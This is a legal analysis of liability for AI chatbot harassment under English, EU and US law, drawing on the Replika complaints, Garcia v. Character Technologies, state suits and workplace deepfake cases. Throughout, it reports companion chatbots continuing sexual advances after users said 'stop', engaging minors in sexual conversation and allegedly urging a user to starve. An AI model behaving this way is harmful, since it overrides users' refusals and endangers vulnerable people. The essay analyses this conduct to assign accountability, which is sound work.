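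However, the claims that survived in *Mobley* concern disparate impact, and a harassment claim is normally quite different. The agency theory also requires a principal, and Luka runs Replika for itself, so the theory adds nothing to the "friend" complaint. It also does not cover a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download because, as Chang accepts, nobody has delegated anything to that developer.

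### Vicarious liability

The taskforce concludes that, under English law, a company cannot be vicariously liable for a chatbot as it can for an employee. Mishcon de Reya explains that one person can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable if a human employee uses AI negligently.

American scholars are more open to the idea. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that the rule on employers "could plausibly be extended to AI agents" acting for their designers or users. Its attraction is that an employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. But a court would first have to find that the program had committed a wrong, and to do that it would have to decide what standard a program must meet. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge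 programs objectively would supply one. An English judge would probably leave that step to Parliament.

The user is left to look for a human employee who was at fault, such as a manager at Luka who ignored the complaints. Ignoring complaints may be negligent, but English negligence law does not normally compensate distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The Equality Act and the 1997 Act do compensate such distress, but only if the user shows that somebody harassed them. A user who can prove only carelessness may therefore recover nothing for the humiliation and anxiety that harassment usually causes.

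### Duties that cannot be delegated

Some duties stay with a company or public body even when it pays someone else to do the work. The leading English case, Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), concerned a pupil injured in a swimming lesson that the council had contracted out. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust can't defend itself by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken on. A&O Shearman notes that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

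This is the most promising route for people who depend on an institution. A school that gives its pupils a tutoring chatbot, or a care home that gives residents a companion chatbot, would struggle to blame the supplier if the chatbot sent sexual messages. Employers also owe a duty of this kind, to provide a safe system of work.

But such duties are rare, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out, and an ordinary consumer app probably does not owe one to adults who choose to download it. It is also uncertain whether an institution that owes one is liable when nobody was careless. In *Woodland*, the institution answers for the contractor's negligence. If a developer had tested its chatbot properly and the messages still came as a surprise, the school could argue that there was no negligence to answer for. On Mishcon de Reya's broader account of the Statement, the party that owes the duty is likely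 to be liable where AI causes a harm that party was bound to protect against.

### Autonomy, foresight and proof

A claimant in negligence must also prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the carelessness. For the "friend" complaint, the question might be whether the advances would have continued if Luka had installed a filter that detected refusals.

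According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects this test to work in many AI cases and suggests simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. That seems practical here, because an expert could run the same conversation through the same model many times, with and without the filter, and count the advances. The comparison would require Luka to have kept the old model and its settings, and Replika has changed models several times. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that if records are missing because the defendant failed in a duty to keep them, a court can read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

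Sometimes two parties contribute to a harm that neither contribution would have caused alone. The taskforce imagines two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution past a threshold. Under English law, both may be liable because each materially contributed to the damage. A similar case could arise if a developer carelessly tuned a model towards flirtation, a deployer carelessly gave it an affectionate persona, and the resulting chatbot made advances only because of the combination.

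It is harder to decide whether the system's unpredictability breaks the causal link between the company and the harm. Mandagere reports that the Statement compares an AI system to a child. When an adult carelessly creates a danger and a child sets it off, the adult is usually still liable, even if the child acted deliberately. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on the system's capabilities, how autonomously it acted, and how closely anyone supervised it or should have.

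Law firms have interpreted this differently. Pinsent Masons conclude that more autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. A&O Shearman stress the taskforce's warning that, with highly autonomous agents and groups of agents, courts may struggle to hold providers liable unless the law develops. Both can be right. Autonomy does not itself excuse a company, but it makes unexpected behaviour more common, and behaviour that was truly unexpected might excuse the company.

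Much therefore depends on how broadly the "kind" of act is defined. Almost everything a chatbot does wrong is foreseeable if the kind is "an offensive message", but almost nothing is if it is "this particular threat to this particular person". For Replika, a sensible description would be sexual advances that continue after a refusal, which 177 reviews had described. A company whose email agent publishes an attack on a stranger, when no agent has done anything similar before, has a better case that the act was unforeseeable. APIL, an association of lawyers who act for injured people, warned in its response to the draft that the injured would face a "justice gap" if what a system had learned broke the chain of causation.

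Developers of general-purpose models have more protection. According to Whittaker, they are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. This might not have protected OpenAI over messages Replika sent during the months it ran on GPT-3, because Replika had early access to the model and OpenAI could presumably see what sort of product it was.

The taskforce also suggests that an application developer is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to give developers a reason not to fix faults, but A&O Shearman think other pressures outweigh it, since a company that leaves a known fault unfixed will have more injured users and a weaker defence if it turns out to owe a duty anyway.

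### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Rivers read Air Canada's argument as suggesting that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, and that suggestion would fail in a California court.

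The bill leaves most of a case open to dispute, although its author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). It creates no new claim, so a harassed user still has to prove every element of an existing one, including intent or recklessness where the law requires it. It doesn't assign responsibility among the developer, the company that modified the system and the company that used it. It also expressly lets defendants bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

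The exception for foreseeability is the important one. Defence lawyers will presumably switch from arguing that "it did that by itself" to the similar argument that "nobody could have known it would do that". The switch still helps the claimant, because test results, earlier complaints and the company's own emails can contradict the second argument.

The exception for other people's fault doesn't seem to let a jury assign any fault to an AI system, because the system is neither a person nor an entity in law. The jury has to assign all of it to people and organisations.

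### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this can be unjust. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine when they can predict and control what it does. The maker of a learning machine sets up the learning process but can't foresee everything the machine will do, and neither can its user, so nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. His argument seems to fit a Replika message closely, because nobody wrote the message and the model that produced it changed with users' ratings.

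The usual reply is that the gap in responsibility exists because of the legal rule chosen. The law often makes people pay for events they did not control. An employer pays for an employee's wrong, for example, and an NHS trust may pay for a fault in a tool it chose carefully. Making no company pay is also a choice, and it leaves the loss with the target of the harassment, who generally had the least control.

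That answer works better for compensation than for blame. Although a statute can require a company to pay, it can't make an engineer culpable for something she couldn't prevent, which is one reason criminal liability is much harder to justify. Matthias's argument also depends on how little control people have over the system, and Luka seems to have had some control over the pattern of Replika's messages, if not over individual sentences.

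Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error, blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 to argue that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it tends to absorb the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision, while the people who designed the system receive little of it.

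Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks who should compensate the victim when an HR professional was supervising a discriminatory tool: the professional, the employer or the developer. The same question arises for a moderator who is supposed to check thousands of flagged conversations a day. It is fair to blame a moderator who had time to read a message and the power to stop it, but few moderators will have had both.

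In companion apps, the person closest to the AI's conduct is often the one it harasses. English courts can reduce damages in negligence for a claimant's own fault, and the taskforce's examples include a user "failing to intervene when errors first emerged". Luka might argue that the user should have closed the app. The taskforce expects such reductions mainly where people use AI commercially, and a court should be slow to extend them to someone who tried to intervene by saying "stop" to a product that carried on anyway.

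### Dividing a loss of £100,000

When more than one party is liable, the court has to divide the loss between them. Suppose a bot's harassment costs the target £100,000, and the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to an operator who used a false name and can't be traced.

If each party owes only its own share, the developer pays £50,000 and the deployer £30,000. The target gets £80,000 and bears the missing £20,000, despite having done nothing wrong.

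Under joint liability, each wrongdoer owes the target the full £100,000. The target can collect it all from the developer, which then has to pursue the others. The developer and deployer end up covering the operator's £20,000 between them. If they split it in proportion to their own shares, 50 to 30, the developer takes on £12,500 and the deployer £7,500, bringing their totals to £62,500 and £37,500.

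English law generally makes parties jointly liable when they cause the same damage. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then lets the one that paid recover what is "just and equitable" from the others, so a proportionate split is likely but not automatic. California is less generous to harassment claimants because its Civil Code generally limits each defendant to its own share of non-economic loss, which includes emotional distress, and distress is most of what harassment causes. A company there therefore has a strong reason to blame the missing operator. If it persuades the jury to raise the operator's share from 20% to 40%, and the whole loss is distress, the target gets £60,000.

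Companies can also shift the cost between themselves with an indemnity clause, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. Chang notes that Workday negotiates such clauses with its more than ten thousand business customers. For example, a deployer might agree to indemnify the developer in full or up to a cap of £40,000.

| Arrangement | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Target receives |
|---|---|---|---|
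| Each pays only its own share | £50,000 | £30,000 | £80,000 |
| Joint liability, missing share split in proportion | £62,500 | £37,500 | £100,000 |
| The same, with a full indemnity from the deployer | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| The same, with the indemnity capped at £40,000 | £22,500 | £77,500 | £100,000 |

The target never signed the contract, so the clause doesn't reduce what they can claim. The clause also protects the developer only as far as the deployer can pay. If the deployer goes bankrupt and pays nothing, a developer under joint liability owes the full £100,000 and recovers none of it under the clause. Where each party owes only its share, the target receives only £50,000.

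A&O Shearman describes companies that build on someone else's model as the "squeezed middle", because their customers may hold them liable while the model's developer refuses to share the risk. If such a company must fully indemnify the developer, it pays for harassment even when the fault lies in the developer's tuning, which the company can't change. The developer then has less reason to retune the model.

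## When the developer answers: companion chatbots and defective products

The case for holding a developer responsible is clearest with companion apps. Luka fills nearly every role behind Replika, and the user who chose "friend" is Luka's customer. Luka can't blame an employer for configuring the system badly or a stranger for using it against someone else. It also has the logs and the complaints, and it can change the product.

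Section 26 of the Equality Act and the 1997 Act both require a person who did the harassing, but product liability does not. It makes the maker or supplier of a defective product pay for the harm the product causes, often without proof of fault, so a court doesn't have to decide whose conduct a message was. But product liability exists mainly to compensate injuries. The leading American case against a companion chatbot company involved a death, whereas someone who receives unwanted sexual messages may be upset without being injured in the legal sense.

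### Garcia v. Character Technologies

On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals, and can create their own. Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and its founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

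Garcia alleged that the app's characters had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations. One told him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law said the conversations "would constitute abuse if initiated by a human adult". Unlike the typical Replika complaint, her case did not depend on her son having told the chatbot to stop. She objected to any company having such conversations with a child. She did not sue for harassment.

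The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue.

| Claim | Ruling in May 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Continues | The app is a product so far as the claims concern its design |
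| Negligence | Continues | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16 | Continues | Neither side had argued the point properly |
| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | The defendants allegedly profited from the boy's subscription and data |
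| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | No physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia herself |

The claim Conway dismissed is the closest to harassment. Florida courts have held that sexually explicit comments and invitations to sex are not outrageous enough to support it, and Conway wrote that the conduct must typically include offensive physical contact. A chatbot can't touch anyone, so a harassed user in Florida has very little chance of winning on this claim. Other states may be less strict. The claim based on simulated sexual activity does concern what the chatbot wrote, but the statute behind it protects only children under 16 and requires intent.

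Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway accepted two theories on which it might still be liable, one of which was that Google had supplied a component. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders then left to start the company. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. Conway said it would not be enough if the founders had merely used similar technology that Google had already made public.

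The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge of it and substantial help. Garcia relied on internal research in which Google employees had warned about the dangers of such models. Conway contrasted Google's alleged help with Twitter's service to the terrorist group ISIS, the subject of a 2023 Supreme Court case, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies, while Twitter gave ISIS only what it offered everyone.

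This contrast helps in judging OpenAI's position during the months when Replika used GPT-3. If OpenAI merely gave Luka access on standard terms, its position is closer to Twitter's. If it helped fit the model to a companion app, knowing of the problem, its position is closer to Google's as Garcia described it. OpenAI could also be liable as a component supplier if GPT-3 was itself defective.

No court tested these allegations. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app company's review of court records, the parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026. On 15 October, Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice, so she can't bring it again. The court records do not give the settlement terms. Conway's ruling therefore shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but it is not a finding that the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

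### Would "friend" mode count as a defective product?

A claimant has to show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, that they suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, and that the defect caused that harm.

American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected product liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing, and over *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a claim that its design distracted a driver, and Judge Conway took the same approach. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. Conway accepted these as complaints about design. She reasoned that sexual conversations may have done the harm, but that they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

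The "friend" user should therefore complain that the setting does not work and that the app doesn't recognise a refusal. A complaint that Replika wrote something disgusting is about content, and would probably fail. The distinction can be hard to draw, because a model's tendency to flirt comes from how the company tuned it but appears only in what it writes. Luka could argue that a demand for less flirting is a demand for different content. That argument is weaker against a demand that the app obey the word "stop", since users who enjoy the flirting would notice no difference.

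**Defect.** American states use different tests for defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test favors the user, since someone who selects "friend" does not expect sexual advances. Under the other, courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits and often require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The obvious alternative is a filter that detects a user's refusals, which seems feasible because Replika already filtered messages by category. Luka would answer that such a filter makes mistakes and would irritate users who want romance. An expert would have to measure how often the filter makes mistakes.

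A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn of its dangers. Garcia could argue that she would have taken the app away from her son if she had known the danger, and Conway thought that was enough for the claim to continue. This kind of claim is weaker, though, because under Florida law it fails if the claimant already knew of the risk. An adult who has received three unwanted advances knows that a fourth is likely, so the claim gets weaker as the harassment continues.

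**Harm.** The ordinary harassment complaint usually fails at this step. Florida follows an influential statement of American product law that makes sellers liable for "physical harm" to the user or the user's property. Many states also restrict negligence claims for distress without physical injury. England normally requires a psychiatric illness for product claims, as it does for negligence. A user who felt humiliated for a month but never became ill would probably recover nothing for a defective product, however bad the design was.

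If the user did become ill, a diagnosis of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder may be enough for a claim in England, though some American courts would still require a physical injury. Seeing a doctor early is worthwhile, both for treatment and because a diagnosis made two years later will be much harder to connect to the app.

**Cause.** Rerunning the conversation with a refusal filter could show that a safer design would have prevented the messages, but proving that it would have prevented the illness is harder. Many people come to a companion app because they are already lonely or unwell, and Luka would argue that something else in the user's life caused the illness. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about the chatbot, had blamed social media for Sewell's problems.

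Someone who suffered distress but no illness may do better with consumer law. Garcia's deceptive-practices claim survived because the characters allegedly claimed to be human. The Replika user could similarly argue that selling a "friend" who makes sexual advances is deceptive. But the award could be small. Character.AI's premium version cost $9.99 a month, so a claimant who recovered only a year's subscription would get about $120.

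English contract law may offer more to a paying user. Courts don't normally award damages for distress caused by a breach of contract, but they can where an important purpose of the contract was pleasure, relaxation or peace of mind. A contract for a companion chatbot fits that description very well. No English court appears to have applied this exception to one, and awards of this kind are usually modest, but the user would not need to identify a harasser or have a psychiatric diagnosis.

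### Settlements, a bankruptcy and the state suits

Three other families' suits against Character Technologies, in Texas, Colorado and New York, also ended in October 2026, as part of a global settlement with numerous claimants. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character.AI is more relevant to harassment. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot-harm case by a state. Among other things, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company's chatbots made unwanted sexual remarks or advances to children and other consumers, which is nearly the same as the Replika complaint.

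A version of the complaint with fewer redactions became public in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it describes conversations from 2025 in which a chatbot called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. These remain allegations. Oberoi could not reproduce such behaviour, but the company had added safety measures by then, so this is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaved in 2025. A state has an advantage over a private claimant because it can generally seek penalties and changes to the product without proving that a particular user became ill.

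Other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under consumer-protection law. Florida sued in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Moen reports that no court had ruled on those suits by late October.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against the company but not against other defendants, and governments can often continue to enforce the law. In August the law firm Gibbs Mura had filed a new design-defect suit against Character Technologies and Google, according to the firm's *Character AI lawsuits*. Google's liability now matters more in a case like that, because Google may be the only defendant that can pay.

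The company has since picked a buyer for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), from The News International, puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The sale still needs a court hearing in December. Buyers in such sales usually take the business free of earlier claims, so someone the chatbot harassed in 2025 may have to share the sale money with other creditors while the app continues to operate under a new owner.

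The sale also includes the chat histories that claimants would use as evidence. They come from more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to registered minors, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale, partly because, they say, the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests. The company has reminded users that they can export their data or delete their accounts. Anyone with a possible claim would be wise to export their data before deleting their account.

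### What regulators did about Replika

Neither of the two best-known official proceedings against Replika's maker produced a ruling on harassment.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not told them clearly enough how it used their data, and had no working age check despite saying it excluded minors. The authority was worried about children receiving unsuitable replies, but it fined Luka for breaking data protection law.

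The fine goes to the Italian state, not to users. EU data protection law lets individuals claim compensation for distress without a diagnosis, but the distress must result from the unlawful use of their data. A user upset by Replika's sexual messages would have to show that connection, which is hard if the real complaint is about what the chatbot wrote. The finding on age checks would be more useful to a child claiming that the app was badly designed, but it would do almost nothing for an adult.

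The American proceeding is only a complaint. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to investigate Luka. They accused it of deceptive advertising and of designing Replika to make people emotionally dependent. They also objected to the app promoting paid upgrades during emotional or sexual conversations, and 93 of the Google Play reviewers described something similar. Anyone can file an FTC complaint, and the agency doesn't have to act on it. The complaint is evidence that Luka had notice of the accusations from that date, but not that they are true.

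### Free speech

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds plenty of precedent for this, as courts have regularly dismissed suits that blame films, games or songs for a death.

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because speech is expressive and the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are. Garcia's side cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a "talking" cat, in which the court had doubted that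 an animal could have free-speech rights. Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway got it wrong, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the civil-liberties group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Their objection is reasonable, because people read a chatbot's replies as language and get ideas from them, and readers still have an interest in a text that nobody wrote.

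A court may not have to settle this in a harassment case, though. In Rowan v. Post Office (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them sexual advertisements. The advertisements were speech, but the sender had no right to force them on an unwilling recipient. Someone who has typed "stop" is also an unwilling recipient, and a company can hardly rely on that person's right to hear more. The defence is stronger against a court order changing the app for everybody, including adults who want sexual conversations.

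A widow suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has asked a federal court to reject the same free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not cover information the service created or developed, even in part.

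Luka's model writes Replika's advances, so it is difficult to see who the "somebody else" would be. Luka could point to the training data or to the user's own messages, but neither contains the reply. The *Garcia* ruling doesn't discuss Section 230. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), a judge in a case about social media advertising recently accepted that a platform's generative tools might make it a creator of unlawful content. That ruling came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks AI developers have more to fear from design-defect claims than from the kinds of claim that Section 230 traditionally blocks.

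The Section 230 defence gets stronger as users contribute more of the content. If a stranger designed a character to be sexually aggressive, a platform could argue that the stranger provided the harmful part. Against this, Garcia alleged that custom characters on Character.AI still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If the advance on an app such as Linky came from another user and not from an AI character, Section 230 would probably protect the company completely.

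### Blaming the user

Companies also argue that the user broke the rules or accepted the risk. In Raine v. OpenAI, another suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI said the boy had misused ChatGPT and violated its terms. Misuse can defeat or reduce a product claim, but generally only if the company could not have foreseen it. Nothing in the "friend" complaint looks like misuse.

Terms of service may still matter because many American companies require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, which could keep a harassment claim out of court. But children can usually cancel their contracts, and Garcia cancelled any her son had made with the app's developer. In Britain and the EU, a company can't use its terms to exclude liability for injury caused by a defective product.

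An age limit is a good defence only if it works, and it does not answer an adult's complaint. Until August 2024, Character.AI's app was rated suitable for children of 12. In autumn 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports. In American federal courts, claimants cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, because allowing this would discourage companies from improving their products. They can still use it to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies that.

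The most plausible of these defences is that the user consented by choosing a mode, but, as under section 26, choosing romance doesn't excuse advances after a refusal. If the user chose "friend" mode, the menu helps the user's case, because Luka told its customers that they could have a friend and a court can judge the product against that description.

### Europe's new directive and Britain's old Act

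The EU has largely settled whether software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems, however the company supplies them. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, so it won't cover the Replika messages of 2022. For an older app that changes every few weeks, lawyers will probably argue about which version's release date counts.

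Several of the new rules are well suited to claims about companion chatbots. A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which is relevant to a model that Luka tuned on users' ratings. The court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The makers of defective components can also be liable, so a claimant could sue the company that trained the underlying model.

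The directive still requires an injury. It covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, which includes depression but not ordinary humiliation. Under its preamble, discrimination and invasions of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim. A user who was harassed but did not become ill must therefore rely on other laws, such as the EU's equality rules.

Britain has no equivalent reform in force. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Parliament passed the Act before people downloaded software, and an app supplied without a disc or a device probably falls outside it. Even if an app did qualify, the user would have to prove an injury, because distress alone is not enough. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of these rules in 2025.

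A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have done more to help people claim compensation for distress. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims under national law, and some national laws compensate distress more readily than product liability does. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. It completed the withdrawal that October.

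In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would go further than any of these laws. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict terms of service that waive a developer's liability. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

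| Law | Is a chatbot app a product? | Is distress without illness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida product law, as applied in *Garcia* | Yes, for claims about its design | Probably not |
| EU directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes | No |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain | Probably not | No |
| AI LEAD Act, as introduced | Yes | Yes, in principle |

The last entry in the table matters most for harassment. As introduced, the bill counts emotional distress as a harm in its own right, so the user who chose "friend" could sue over a defective design without first becoming ill. Developers will object that almost any conversation can upset somebody, which is a fair worry about a single clumsy reply. A court could address this by requiring serious distress and a specific defect, such as an app that ignores the word "stop".

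## When the deployer answers: employers and AI at work

Unlike a Replika user, an employee who gets her shifts, targets and feedback from a chatbot probably had no say in choosing it. Her employer chose it, so the employer is the deployer and usually the first party she would think of suing.

How far the employer is liable depends mainly on what people did and what they left to the software. Three situations need separate treatment:

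- A colleague uses AI to harass someone, for example by making a fake sexual video.
- An employee sends on harassing text that an AI tool drafted.
- An AI tool harasses a worker with no human in between.

### A colleague who uses AI to harass

Collin Overend Pearson, who is gay, has been a Washington State Patrol trooper for about 19 years. On 19 December 2025 he sued the state, a sergeant and another trooper. According to KIRO 7, he alleges that agency staff used AI that month to make a video of him and another uniformed trooper kissing. A voice in it says "this is SWAT training, no homo", and many troopers allegedly shared it. He claims discrimination and retaliation under state law, invasion of privacy, and violations of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

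Most of the complaint concerns earlier events. Pearson alleges that a captain talked another police department out of hiring him, and that a trooper entered his home without consent after he overslept. According to the suit, the agency later acknowledged that this entry was illegal. KIRO 7 reports that the two officers he is suing were involved in the home visit, and that the complaint attributes the video only to "personnel". His claim over the video therefore seems to rely on the state's responsibility as his employer.

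Before suing, Pearson served a legal claim on the state, which his lawyer described as notice to end the mistreatment. "Instead of stopping, the conduct escalated," the lawyer told Johnson in *An AI deepfake was final straw for a Washington State Trooper*. Notice of earlier discrimination makes it harder for the agency to argue that it had no reason to expect something like the video, though it doesn't prove that anyone in charge knew about it. The agency declined to comment on the allegations.

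Ten days later Bree Smith Friedrichs, known on air as Bree Smith, sued the owner of NewsChannel 5, the Nashville television station where she had been a meteorologist. Nashville Scene reports that she alleges nine years of sexual harassment and discrimination that damaged her health and led her to decline a new contract in January 2025. She claims, among other things, that a colleague called several women a sexist slur, according to The Independent, and that the company ran a sham investigation, according to HRD's *Nashville meteorologist claims Scripps ran sham probe, brushed off deepfakes*.

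Scammers outside the station made semi-nude AI images of Smith and messaged her fans, promising explicit photos to anyone who subscribed to a paid profile. FTVLive's *Nude Images of Anchor Were Not Real* quotes her telling state legislators that she asked her employer for help and was told "nothing could be done". According to her court filings, as reported in FTVLive's *Life After Scripps* (2026), managers also told her that the images were not easily recognisable and that she was letting stress amplify the problem. If they did, it was a poor answer, because the scam only worked if viewers recognised her. NewsChannel 5 strongly disagrees with her lawyers' account and plans to defend itself "aggressively".

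The claims in both suits are still allegations. Metaverse Law's *Deepfakes* lists the suits among current and pending cases, and FTVLive's November 2026 article about Smith's new job does not mention an outcome in her suit.

An employer can lose a case like this even if it had no part in making the image. Under Title VII, an employer is liable for harassment by a co-worker if it knew or should have known about the harassment and did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Schwanda Rountree, an employment lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026), would look first at "what steps the employer took when they became aware". She expects courts also to ask whether anyone used workplace equipment and whether a manager took part. A fake video made outside work can still contribute to a hostile workplace once colleagues circulate it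 and the target finds it hard to do their job.

How somebody made an image matters much less than what the employer did once it found out. In Carranza v. City of Los Angeles (2025), a California appeals court upheld a $4 million award to a police captain after a topless picture, supposedly of her, circulated at work. Metaverse Law calls the picture a deepfake, but a real photograph of a different woman would have raised the same questions about the department's response.

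British law is stricter with employers here. Under section 109 of the Equality Act, an employer is liable for what its employees do in the course of employment, whether or not it knew, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent such conduct. The employer's main defence is that the conduct was not in the course of employment. In Forbes v LHR Airport (2019), an airport employee shared a racist image with her Facebook friends, one of whom showed it to a colleague. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employer was not liable for her post. A deepfake sent to a few friends might also fall outside the course of employment, but one posted to a work chat group probably wouldn't.

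### An employee who sends on what AI drafted

Suppose a manager asks an AI tool to make a warning letter firmer. The employee has epilepsy, and the tool adds that her colleagues are tired of carrying someone with her condition. The manager skims the new draft and sends it.

Wrigleys see no difficulty in this kind of case. The letter is the manager's conduct, it relates to disability, and he need not have meant to insult her. The employer is liable unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent such conduct, and the manager can be personally liable too. The AI's role in writing the letter explains why it is so offensive, but it isn't a defence.

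A message is harder to attribute to a manager the less directly he decided what it says. A manager who approves a batch of 300 feedback emails without opening them has still decided to send those emails, but one who switches on a feature that writes and sends feedback every Friday has decided only that some emails will go out. In the second case, it is more natural to say that the tool is acting alone. An employee who complains should therefore ask who approved the message and what that person could see at the time.

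### A tool that harasses on its own

Wrigleys doubt that an employer can be vicariously liable for harassment by an AI system, because the system is a tool and not a person, so there is no harasser. They think the law's current wording probably leads to the same conclusion even when the employer brought in the system to replace staff. If they are right, an employer could, oddly, reduce its liability for abusive supervisors by replacing them with abusive software.

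But section 40 of the Act also forbids the employer itself to harass its employees. If the tool's output is the employer's own conduct, the worker doesn't need to rely on vicarious liability. Wrigleys list this among the questions future cases might consider.

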